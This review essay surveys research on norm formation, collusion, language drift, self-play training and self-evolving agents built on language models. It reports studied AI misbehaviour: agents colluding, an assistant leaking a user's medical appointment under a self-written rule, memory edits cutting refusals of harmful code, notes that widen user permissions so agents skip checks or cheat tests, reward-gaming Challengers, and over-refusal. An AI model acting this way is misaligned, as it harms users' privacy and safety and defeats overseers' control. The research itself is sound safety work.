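In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the narrowing rule as a standard part of the game. They asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. An agent with that belief would stick to the first letter that worked, and if all agents did this, different pairs would get stuck on different letters. They also argue that agents following a memorised script would ignore a committed minority, and that Llama 3.1 groups wouldn't abandon an established convention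 on their own.

The reply is convincing about bias, because a model can't learn from the literature on coordination games whether to choose Q or M, and different models preferred different letters. The argument about minorities is weaker. An agent that understands coordination games has a good reason to switch when its partners do, so switching doesn't show that it failed to recognise the game.

The critics' test also has a weakness, because asking a model which theory a game resembles prompts it to think of one and doesn't show that it uses the theory while playing. An evaluator can treat a group's convergence as real whatever its cause, but the cause matters for predicting what agents will do in situations that nobody has written about.

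Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, since disguising a familiar one with new symbols probably isn't enough. Ideally, the textbook move would be the wrong one. For example, two agents might score only if they choose neighbouring letters on a ring, and each pair of letters might score only once. Agents that relied on what they had read about coordination would tend to repeat a successful letter, while agents that responded to their scores would switch letters. If a group that kept switching developed a shared pattern, memorised results would be a poor explanation for it.

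Wynn and colleagues studied how a newcomer learns an existing norm, rather than how a norm forms, using rules unlikely to appear in training data. Two agents based on GPT-5-nano answered difficult multiple-choice questions and shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the rule, the two agents replied "No response."

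Newcomers that could see only their last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even with a frontier model. Adding a component designed to infer the rule helped, but the results varied widely between rules and models. The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced, such as one agent's use of lowercase. The better they followed the real rule, the more of these habits they copied. They did so even under a 200-word limit, when the habits included writing a sonnet before each answer.

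The agents may have failed because they had no familiar game to rely on, which would support Barrie and Törnberg. But the task was also much harder, since the newcomer had to guess the rule from silence, whereas the naming game lists the possible choices. The copying is a more direct concern for evaluators, because harmless quirks could spread through a group and pass an adoption threshold without anyone enforcing them.

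### Cooperation over ten generations

In the naming game, agents have no reason to resist agreement. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies a donor game, in which each agent does better by keeping resources that others want it to give away.

Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, the software pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give. The other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so a donor can benefit from giving only if its reputation leads other agents to give to it later. The donor can judge its partner's reputation by what that partner gave last time, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

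After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each writes its own one-sentence strategy. Only these strategies change between generations, while the model's weights stay fixed. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations five times for each of three models, all now old.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and several runs improved before cooperation collapsed. The agents' strategies changed in the same direction as wealth. In one example, the opening donation rose from 40% in the first generation to 62% in the tenth with Claude, but fell from 20% to 6% with GPT-4o.

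Cooperation failed in two of the five Claude runs, which the average doesn't show. In the first generation, agents in those two runs gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs to start above some threshold for cooperation to succeed. This fits the data, but five runs aren't enough to establish it.

In a second version, donors could spend units to take away twice as many from their partner. Claude groups became somewhat richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times across all five runs. The threat of punishment may have been enough to cause the improvement, or the improvement may be luck, since the runs varied so much. Gemini groups punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

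It is also unclear how much of the change comes from selection. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, donations will rise even if the survivors are picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less so.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the missing control, although in a different game and with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty agents with different system prompts (standing instructions) solved arithmetic problems for money. When one went bankrupt, the model rewrote a successful agent's prompt to create a replacement. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know how they were paid. In the control, the researchers removed agents at random and copied random survivors. The averages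 over ten runs were:

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens used, round 1 | Tokens used, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| A charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points with fines and by 29 points in the control, which replaced agents at random. The rise in the control wasn't statistically significant, and the control replaced more agents per round, which gave rewriting more chances to have an effect. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the result with fines could easily credit selection for changes that came from rewriting. Running the donor game with random survivors would show whether rewriting contributed to the changes there.

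The second row shows a different risk. Selecting for agents that wrote less made the population less accurate, because those agents also calculated less carefully. This happened even though nobody rewarded wrong answers and no individual agent changed during the experiment.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) changes how reputations spread by having self-interested agents gossip publicly in a similar donation game. Again, no pair meets more than once.

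### Punishing cheats, and punishing the punishers

Enforcing a norm often puts the enforcer at a disadvantage, so each agent would rather leave it to others. A metanorm addresses this by governing how agents respond to violations, for example by requiring them to punish anyone who fails to punish a cheat. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) credits the term to the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

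Axelrod's simulations in the 1980s used simple agents with two traits, boldness (willingness to cheat) and vengefulness (willingness to punish). As *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* recounts, vengeful agents at first drove boldness down. But punishing also hurt the punisher, so vengefulness became rare, cheating returned and the norm collapsed. Adding a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish cheaters, gave agents a strong incentive to stay vengeful.

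*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) repeated the game with seven GPT-4 agents that could talk. An honest agent scored 50 points on average, and cheating added 30. An agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. An agent that maximizes only its own score has no reason to do this unless it expects to lose 90 points for not doing so.

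The researchers told each agent how bold and vengeful to be. Groups with high values for both traits punished most, but their ten runs differed greatly. In some, no agent punished another. In two, nearly all the agents cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished because the others judged them to be disrupting order.

Horiguchi and colleagues describe this as a metanorm that emerged naturally. It is a rule about punishment, but it has the opposite effect to Axelrod's because it protects cheats. An evaluator who only counted sanctions would record an active norm but miss that it favoured cheating. The experiment used seven agents, one model and traits set by the prompt, so it shows that such a reversal is possible but not that agents would develop it by themselves.

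Anagnou and Salge point out that in all these experiments, including the donor game and the naming game, the researchers chose the agents' goal, usually earning points. The results show that agents can sustain a norm when given such a goal, but not which norms they would form in a job without a score.

### Collusion that spreads through a shared history

Agents can also pick up behaviour that their developers trained them to avoid. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had eight agents based on Qwen3-8B decide at the same time whether to collude. The colluders gained if enough agents colluded. Otherwise they lost, and the agents that stayed out kept what they had. The game lasted three rounds, and the number of colluders needed was 2, 4, 6 or 8.

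After each round, the software added all eight decisions and their rewards to a shared history, which every agent received in its next prompt. Nothing else was updated, including the model's weights. Before the game, the researchers had trained some versions of the model not to collude, using two standard methods called DPO and GRPO.

When collusion needed four agents to succeed, the initial collusion rate was 77% for the untrained model, 57% after DPO and 36% after GRPO. Collusion became more common over the rounds when it needed two or four agents, even in the trained versions. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed, and the shared history then reduced collusion, often to almost zero.

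In one run with a GRPO-trained model and a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Han and colleagues call this imitation, but the agents may simply have learned what paid. In one of the scenarios, successful colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 and unsuccessful ones by 0.8. If p is the chance of success, colluding pays on average when

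1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1

which means when p is above 50%. Seeing five agents succeed is good evidence that it is. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show agents whether collusion had paid off but not how many of their peers had chosen it.

The percentages are also based on few decisions. There were seven scenarios with eight agents each, and the three initial rates match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56. Samples of this size are enough to detect large changes, but not to compare the training methods precisely.

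In a second experiment, with a more reassuring result, eight agents negotiated a number over six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. Agents based on GPT-4.1-mini and on an untrained Qwen3-4B model increasingly moved against their assigned direction. Agents that had received DPO training for their roles rarely did so in any round.

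## Experiments with agents retrained on their own interactions

Retraining agents on their own interactions can also cause drift in their weights. Researchers first saw this in small translation and image-description models, several years before agents based on large language models became common.

### Translators that stopped writing English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained two translation agents together. Agent A translated French photo captions into English, and agent B translated A's English into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. In the joint training, A's reward depended on the probability B assigned to the correct German caption after reading A's message, and nothing in the reward required that message to be English. Meanwhile, B trained on the correct German captions.

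The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | A's English | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only B trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both trained, with a reward for plausible English | 21.6 to 25.1 | 26.9 to 27.7 |
| Both trained, with rewards for plausible English and for matching the photo | 23.7 to 26.2 | 27.8 to 28.1 |

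When both agents trained without constraints, the score for agent A's English fell by more than half while the German improved. An evaluator who looked only at the German would have recorded a success. This is language drift, in which the language agents use with each other moves away from ordinary usage because their reward doesn't depend on keeping it.

The second row is a control. With A frozen, the German still improved by 6.1 points, so about three-quarters of the 8.2-point gain required no change in A's English. That part probably came from B adapting to photo captions. In the last two rows, the agents that stayed closer to English also produced better German, which shows that better performance didn't require drift.

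An agent rewarded for plausible English can still produce fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the subject. Lee and colleagues give the hypothetical example of agents that say "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. To address this, they added visual grounding, a reward based on how well a separate model could match A's message to the right photo. Grounding helped little without the reward for plausible English (A's score was 14.2), but the combination worked best.

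Agent A also tended to repeat the same word because its reward did not discourage long messages, so the researchers had to cap message length. The same problem appeared again years later in much larger models that write their own training questions.

### Fluent messages with a private meaning

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether people could still understand agents after joint training. A speaker agent saw two cartoon scenes and described one of them, and a listener had to pick the right one. Most of the speakers had learned to write captions from human examples. The researchers distinguish three kinds of drift and propose a measure for each:

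| Kind of drift | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The message is no longer natural English | log p(m), the log-probability of message m under an ordinary language model |
| Semantic | The words no longer fit the picture, such as "tree" for the ground | log p(m given i), the same for a model that also sees picture i |
| Pragmatic | The partner understands something that a person wouldn't | The partner's success rate minus a human listener's |

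On the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing gives 50%, the results were:

| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people | log p(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Game reward only | 98% | 50% | |
| Captions, then game reward | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
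| Captions and game reward at once | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Frozen caption writer, with a trained component that picks among its drafts | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

The speaker that learned only from the game did best with its partner, but people couldn't understand it at all. The result in the fifth row is more likely to mislead a developer. Multitask training, in which the speaker kept practising captions while it played, seemed much better than training on captions alone when tested with the partner, but it did 7 points worse with people. Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements per speaker, so a gap of that size is probably real, though chance could explain some of it.

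In the most successful remedy, the caption writer produced 20 drafts and training changed only the component that picked one. This prevents the wording from degenerating, but it can work only if one of the drafts is suitable. Another remedy trained the speaker with a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed. That raised human success from 69% to 75% for the speaker in the fourth row, but the multitask speaker did slightly worse with people than before.

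Pragmatic drift can also occur when every message is fluent and true. In another test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. When training changed only the component that chose the caption, the partner picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also changed how both agents processed images, the partner's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and its partner still picked the right one, apparently because the two had learned some extra meaning for the caption during training.

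This problem is harder for an evaluator to detect than gibberish, because the agents' messages are in correct English and describe the picture accurately. An LLM judge would probably give them full marks. Pairing the speaker with a listener that had no part in its training would reveal the problem. That listener needn't be human, since success with the fixed listener predicted success with people.

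### Training on debates

Today's language models start with a far better command of language, and researchers usually retrain them to make them better at reasoning. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, used debates to produce the training data:

1. Three copies of a model each answer a question.
2. Each agent reads a summary of the others' answers and gives a revised answer.
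3. The majority's final answer becomes the label. Nobody checks whether it is correct.
4. Three "generation" models each retrain on their own first answers, keeping only those that matched the label.
5. Three "critic" models each retrain on their own exchanges that ended at the label, including some that began with a different answer.
6. The retrained models debate the questions again, and the process repeats.

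The training set was 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the test used another 500. Accuracy for the two models that went through several rounds was:

| | Phi-3 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 45.6% | 16.6% |
| Debate without training | 53.4% | 18.2% |
| Debate after one round of training | 58.8% | 22.5% |
| Debate after five rounds | 66.0% | 28.2% |

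For comparison, Subramaniam and colleagues retrained a single model on all the answers that matched the labels and had copies of it debate. It reached 56.8% with Phi-3 and 19.2% with Mistral after one round, and further rounds made it worse. They explain that the answers left after a debate tend to be similar in style and method. A model that trains on them repeatedly settles on a small range of responses, so its copies have few different responses to draw on when they debate. Separate models each learn from their own answers, so they can keep different approaches.

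Their measurements of variety fit this explanation. One of them is

diversity = 1 − (share of agents whose final answer matches the majority)

One measure of diversity equals 1/3 when two of three agents agree. The others compared the meanings of the agents' answers and calculated how improbable one agent's text was under another agent's model. Over five rounds, diversity held steady or rose among the separately trained models, depending on the measure, and fell clearly for the single model. Making the single model's word choices more random didn't raise its accuracy to that of the separate models, so the diversity that helps a debate isn't just randomness.

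The evidence for separate training is weaker after one round. With Phi-3, the separately trained models led the single retrained model by 2 points, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2. When Subramaniam and colleagues tested the separate generation models without critics on MATH, they scored below the single retrained model for all four base models, although two of the gaps were only 0.2 points. The critics therefore seem to account for the early advantage. The evidence for variety comes mainly from the later rounds, which cover two base models and one set of problems.

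Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, trained a single model on debates between agents, because running one model takes less compute than running several. The retrained model then replaced its predecessor in the next debate. Across six base models, one round raised accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of difficult school mathematics problems, by 8.9 points on average. The retrained models also scored 2.4 points higher than the three-agent debates that had produced their training data. A second round improved accuracy little and often reduced it. The smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, gained 13.9 points in the first round and lost 2.8 in the second.

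Both studies therefore found that a single model gets most of the benefit of debate data in the first round. The later losses are small compared with the first gain, so the pattern is closer to a plateau than a collapse. Srivastava and colleagues link the losses to the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive versions of Qwen 1.5B was 0.37 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.19 at 0.4, where the second-round losses were also smaller.

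### One model sets questions for another

In the debate experiments, people supplied the questions. Self-play systems remove this input too. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

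1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. A question on which five of ten answers match earns the full reward of 1, while one on which nine match earns 0.2. The Challenger thus learns to write questions that the Solver finds hard but not hopeless. The Solver then trains on questions for which three to seven answers matched, and earns a reward for giving the majority answer.

Average scores on mathematics tests written by people show how three sizes of Qwen3 developed:

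| Iteration | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that every model eventually deteriorates, but that larger models improve for longer first. Their three models, from smallest to largest, peaked after one, two and three iterations. The evidence for an effect of size is weak, because there are only three models and the middle one scored just 0.01 points higher after its second iteration than after its first. All three models also ended well above their starting scores.

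An additional comparison shows how much the feedback between the two models contributes. Huang and colleagues trained some Solvers on questions from a Challenger that had never learned from the Solver's answers. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the full loop gained 7.4 points and this control gained 2.4, so about two-thirds of the improvement depended on the Challenger's training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 5.1 and 3.5 points, and the share was only a third. (Scores for the same model differ by about a point in different parts of the paper, so these shares are approximate.)

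The labels become less accurate as the loop runs. VentureBeat reports that 79% of them were correct in the first iteration and 63% by the third, judged against a stronger model, so by then more than a third of the labels rewarded a wrong answer. The decline doesn't show that the Solver was losing ability, because the questions were also getting harder. The 4-billion-parameter model still improved slightly in the third iteration, so training can evidently work even when many labels are wrong. It is unclear whether the wrong labels caused the drop that followed, since the questions were also changing in other ways.

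Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, reran R-Zero and tracked the questions its Challenger generated. The variety of the questions, measured by distinct pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It then rose again, but the questions had also become much longer, and longer texts naturally contain more distinct word pairs. Yu and colleagues also attribute much of the questions' growing difficulty to their length. The Challenger had learned to earn its reward by lengthening its questions, much like the translator that kept repeating words. An evaluator who relied on the variety score alone would have missed this and could have mistaken the later rise for a recovery, which is a reason to record output length alongside any measure of diversity.

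### Loops that keep improving

Yu and colleagues tried to stabilise the loop with a small amount of human data. Their system, R-Few, shows the Challenger up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and the Solver trains on human questions as well as generated ones. The examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. The average scores on nine tests were:

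| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With human examples, the questions stayed varied and their length stayed steady. This fits Hardt's calculation that a modest, steady supply of real data can keep a loop from drifting, although 1% here is a share of WebInstruct and not of each round's training data. The scores are harder to interpret because even 1% of the collection is about 2,300 good questions, which would probably help a Solver without any loop. Training a Solver on the human questions alone would show how much of the gain comes from those questions and how much from a more stable Challenger.

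*Absolute Zero* (2025) and *Dr. Zero* (2026) train models without human-written questions, but they are not closed systems because each gets outside information from a tool. In *Absolute Zero*, one model writes and solves programming tasks, which a computer can check by running the code. *Dr. Zero*, the framework behind one of Wang and colleagues' closed Qwen3-8B runs, relies on an external search environment.

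Self-play systems need a judge model for tasks such as essay writing, where no program can check whether an answer is good. A fixed judge eventually stops being useful because the Solver learns everything the judge can distinguish. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore retrains the judge along with the other two models, the Solver and the Challenger. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which the researchers assume in advance that one is better, because learning from its own scores might reinforce its biases. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer questions. In the other, an answer that the models assembled from smaller subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

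J-Zero kept improving for at least ten iterations, while the systems that Chu and colleagues compared it with got worse after two. It beat them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. This is the clearest evidence so far that a self-play loop doesn't have to deteriorate after a few iterations.

This result isn't evidence that a loop can work without outside information, because the judge started as an existing reward model that could already distinguish better answers from worse ones fairly well. The assumed ranking of answers could also skew the judge's scores. For instance, answers assembled from subtasks are probably longer, so the judge might learn to prefer length, and the Solver would then learn to write longer answers. Comparing the judge's scores for long and short answers of equal quality in each iteration would show whether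 this happens.

All of these self-play studies measured how well the models reason or answer questions. Their scores wouldn't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests, a behavior that deteriorated in Wang and colleagues' closed systems.

### Ten generations of text

The self-play systems select their data heavily, so their results are little evidence of what happens when models learn from one another's writing without such selection. Guo and colleagues tested this using the theory of iterated learning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 new ones, and trained the next generation on those, for ten generations. Each generation started from the original model, so drift could pass between generations only through the text, as it would if different developers trained on the same web pages. They repeated each condition five times and also ran the experiment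 with Mistral 7B.

They made five predictions, and report that all of them held for both models. The figures for LLaMA-2 without any filtering were:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions fade before common ones | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its variety, and the most common quarter kept 88% |
| Word forms become more regular | The regularity score for English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87 |
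| Constructions that depend on context disappear before basic sentence patterns | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 |
| The link between form and meaning first becomes more systematic, then less | The score went from 0.41 to 0.47 in generation 3, then to 0.31 |
| The distribution of words narrows | The exponent of the word-frequency curve fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

By the third generation the models were writing "wringed" for "wrung", while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The models' German and Turkish also became more regular. Rhetorical questions were among the constructions that disappeared early. Any theory of model collapse would predict the loss of rare forms, but the order in which forms disappear is useful to know because a test of basic grammar would miss the early stages.

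The last row is weaker evidence of narrowing than it looks, because a lower exponent in a word-frequency curve means that words differ less in how often they occur. The loss of rare constructions is stronger evidence.

Guo and colleagues regard the fourth prediction as the critical one because ordinary accounts of model collapse predict a steady decline in the score. The score is the correlation between how much pairs of sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in structure. "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The nurse handed a form to the patient" have the same roles and the same structure, so pairs like this raise the score. According to the theory, learners favour patterns that are easy to learn, which first makes language more systematic. If nothing rewards being understood, they keep simplifying until the language can no longer express distinctions.

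The early rise might instead come from the models cleaning up messy human text. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues started another chain with artificial text that was already completely regular. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The fall is clear, but the five runs of the main experiment ended between 0.29 and 0.33, so a rise of 0.02 is well within the usual variation. Cleanup therefore remains a possible explanation for the early rise.

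Filtering gave a clearer result. In one condition, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether a reader could recover its information, whether it was consistent and whether it survived summarising, and the researchers kept the best 70%. In another, they kept a random 70%. After ten generations, the form–meaning score was 0.48 with the quality filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.31 with no filter. Using a judge from a different model family gave 0.47. Random filtering made little difference, so the improvement came from selecting text that a reader could use. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' translators needed a reward tied to meaning as well as one for fluency.

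Even with the quality filter, the language drifted. The form–meaning score rose as high as 0.51, above the 0.43 that Guo and colleagues measured in human writing, and irregular verb forms declined by 15%, compared with 43% without a filter. The judge was a larger model that never retrained on the chain's output, so the result, like J-Zero's, supports adding an outside signal but doesn't show that the chain could have corrected itself.

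Guo and colleagues found that a lower temperature made the changes faster. The form–meaning score ended at 0.24 with a temperature of 0.5, and at 0.37 with a temperature of 1.0. Srivastava and colleagues recommend lowering the temperature for small models because it keeps each version closer to the last and protects accuracy. Both can be right, since Srivastava and colleagues measured mathematics over two rounds, while Guo and colleagues measured language over ten generations. But an operator who lowers the temperature to keep an agent's scores stable may speed up the loss of variety in its writing.

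## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own memory, instructions and tools

An agent with fixed weights can still change its behavior by editing the files it works from. This is cheaper than retraining and works with commercial models whose weights the developer can't access.

### The reflect-and-store cycle

Most of these self-evolving agents follow a similar cycle, which Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, describe roughly as follows:

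1. The agent attempts a task and gets feedback from a user or from its environment.
2. It reflects on the attempt and writes down what it learned.
3. It promotes some of these lessons by editing its standing instructions, its memory or its tools.
4. On later tasks, it works from the edited files.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the last step as

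y = π([x; M(x)])

where π is the model, x is the new task, M(x) is the stored experience that the software retrieves for it, and y is the output.

In an example from Das and colleagues, Grok 4.3 worked as a personal assistant for a fictional user, Alice. It saved a rule for family logistics, such as planning trips with her father. Under this rule, it was to share full details without being asked, and to treat "identity, health, financial, insurance, and relationship details as shareable". Later, Alice wanted to tell a friend that a morning appointment might make her late for dinner. The assistant told him that she was having a gynaecological check-up, and named her doctor and clinic.

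A copy of the assistant that couldn't edit its files passed the same test. The case is ambiguous, though, because Alice had asked for her "usual complete coordination note" with the context of the appointment. The saved rule made the assistant more likely to take her literally when it should have considered who would read the message.

### Four pathways to misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term misevolution for self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. The study tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which a system calls its models and combines their answers).

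All the models that retrained on data they had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing harmful. Safety declined gradually in a 200-step run that tested it every ten steps. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. SEAgent, the computer-use agent whose unsafe completion rate rose after self-training, also lost its tendency to avoid phishing sites.

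For memory, the researchers had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise its strategies over three rounds of fixing software bugs. For workflow, a program spent 20 iterations looking for the arrangement of model calls that solved the most programming tasks. They then gave both systems requests for harmful code:

| | Before | After | After, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
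| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generated three answers and selected one. This looked harmless, but the selection step tended to favor detailed answers. In one case it selected a program that fully communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

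Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds led to high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. The researchers used only ten test requests at each point, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the logs show how a single event could have caused it.

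The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. Eight models each handled 25 pairs of tasks, in which they could build a tool for the first task and reuse it in a riskier second one. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 34.5% the saved tool was flawed, and in the other 31% the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The results don't include agents that faced the second task without a saved tool, so it is unclear how much of the risk came from reuse. In another test, agents refused at most 7% of public software projects with hidden malicious code, a serious weakness but not drift, since it was there from the start.

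Agents that retrain on their own work also need a reliable way to choose what to learn from. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small Qwen3 agents for simulated periods of up to a year and retrained them every night on attempts that a judge had accepted. Agents that judged their own work improved and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried a separate model that judged users' reactions. One version counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed. Across 97 two-week runs, agents with more failed attempts among their lessons tended to perform worse (rank correlation −0.81). For two weeks, an improved judge kept four of five runs close to the level of agents trained on true outcomes. By day 60 they had declined to the level of the self-judging agents, although the few lessons they received were still accurate. Kongsilp measured ability rather than safety,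 but counting thanks as success resembles the refund agent's mistake of treating a pleased customer as proof of good work.

### Why harmless experience can weaken safety

Zhao and colleagues tested whether experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe. Agents based on seven models completed ordinary web or household tasks, stored lessons from them and retrieved three at each step. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful browser tasks that five of the models carried out:

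| Model | Before | With stored lessons | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The last column shows a test of whether the longer context caused the change. The researchers removed the lessons and had GPT-4o expand the instructions to the same length. The rates returned almost to their starting values, so the content of the lessons probably mattered more than their length. However, the expanded instructions also contained extra clarifications and constraints, which may have made the agents more careful. A better control would add equally long text unrelated to acting or caution.

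Annotators then examined cases in which stored lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these lessons described how to do something but not when to refuse. Some actions, such as lighting a flame, were also harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lesson had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. Some of the apparent loss of safety may therefore be a gain in ability, because those agents may have been just as likely to attempt harm before but unable to complete the task.

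In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, the share of successful attacks on Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continued decline in safety, but the evidence is weak because, with 657 test cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points. In the shorter runs, safety fell mostly in the early steps and then levelled off, and none of the models returned to its original level.

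Real agents also encounter harmful requests, so the researchers added experience from 50 harmful tasks. Storing successful completions of these tasks made GPT-4o less safe. Storing refusals limited the harm, even when the memory also held completions, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, a problem called over-refusal.

More recent models have this problem with notes they write themselves. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent later wrote a note about the session. The researchers then gave the note to a new agent facing a simulated high-stakes task, such as changing a payment, where a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, agents skipped the check less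 than 1% of the time. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it 66% to 81% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

An agent can go too far when it writes a note or when it acts on one. Suppose the user allows unconfirmed deletions during one clean-up. If the agent writes "act without asking", the note leaves out the condition, so even an agent that follows it exactly will go wrong. An agent that reads the original conversation can see the condition but may still ignore it. Agents given raw transcripts took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases. Transcripts were usually less harmful than notes, but could be just as harmful on tasks with a batch of decisions.

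Of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had. The breadth of the notes didn't consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely, so an operator can't assess the risk just by reading them. Moving the memory elsewhere in the agent's input may not help either, since *The Compliance Trap* (2026) found that memories that conflicted with the task were as harmful in the system prompt as at the bottom of the page the agent was reading.

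The effect varies between models. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents wrote notes while correctly updating outdated software tests, then worked on a benchmark where passing the tests required breaking the specification. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5. The researchers chose situations where the notes no longer applied, so these rates don't measure how often agents would make such mistakes in ordinary use.

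### SEABench and its search for failures

Das and colleagues built SEABench to find harmful self-edits and trace their effects. It has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of three writable surfaces (instructions, memory procedures and tools), four areas of a personal assistant's work and four kinds of harm. The harms are privacy violations, using information or rules in the wrong context, presenting guesses as facts, and weakening safeguards. In each sequence, the agent can edit itself during five tasks. The researchers then freeze its files and give it five safety tests, each of which it can complete safely.

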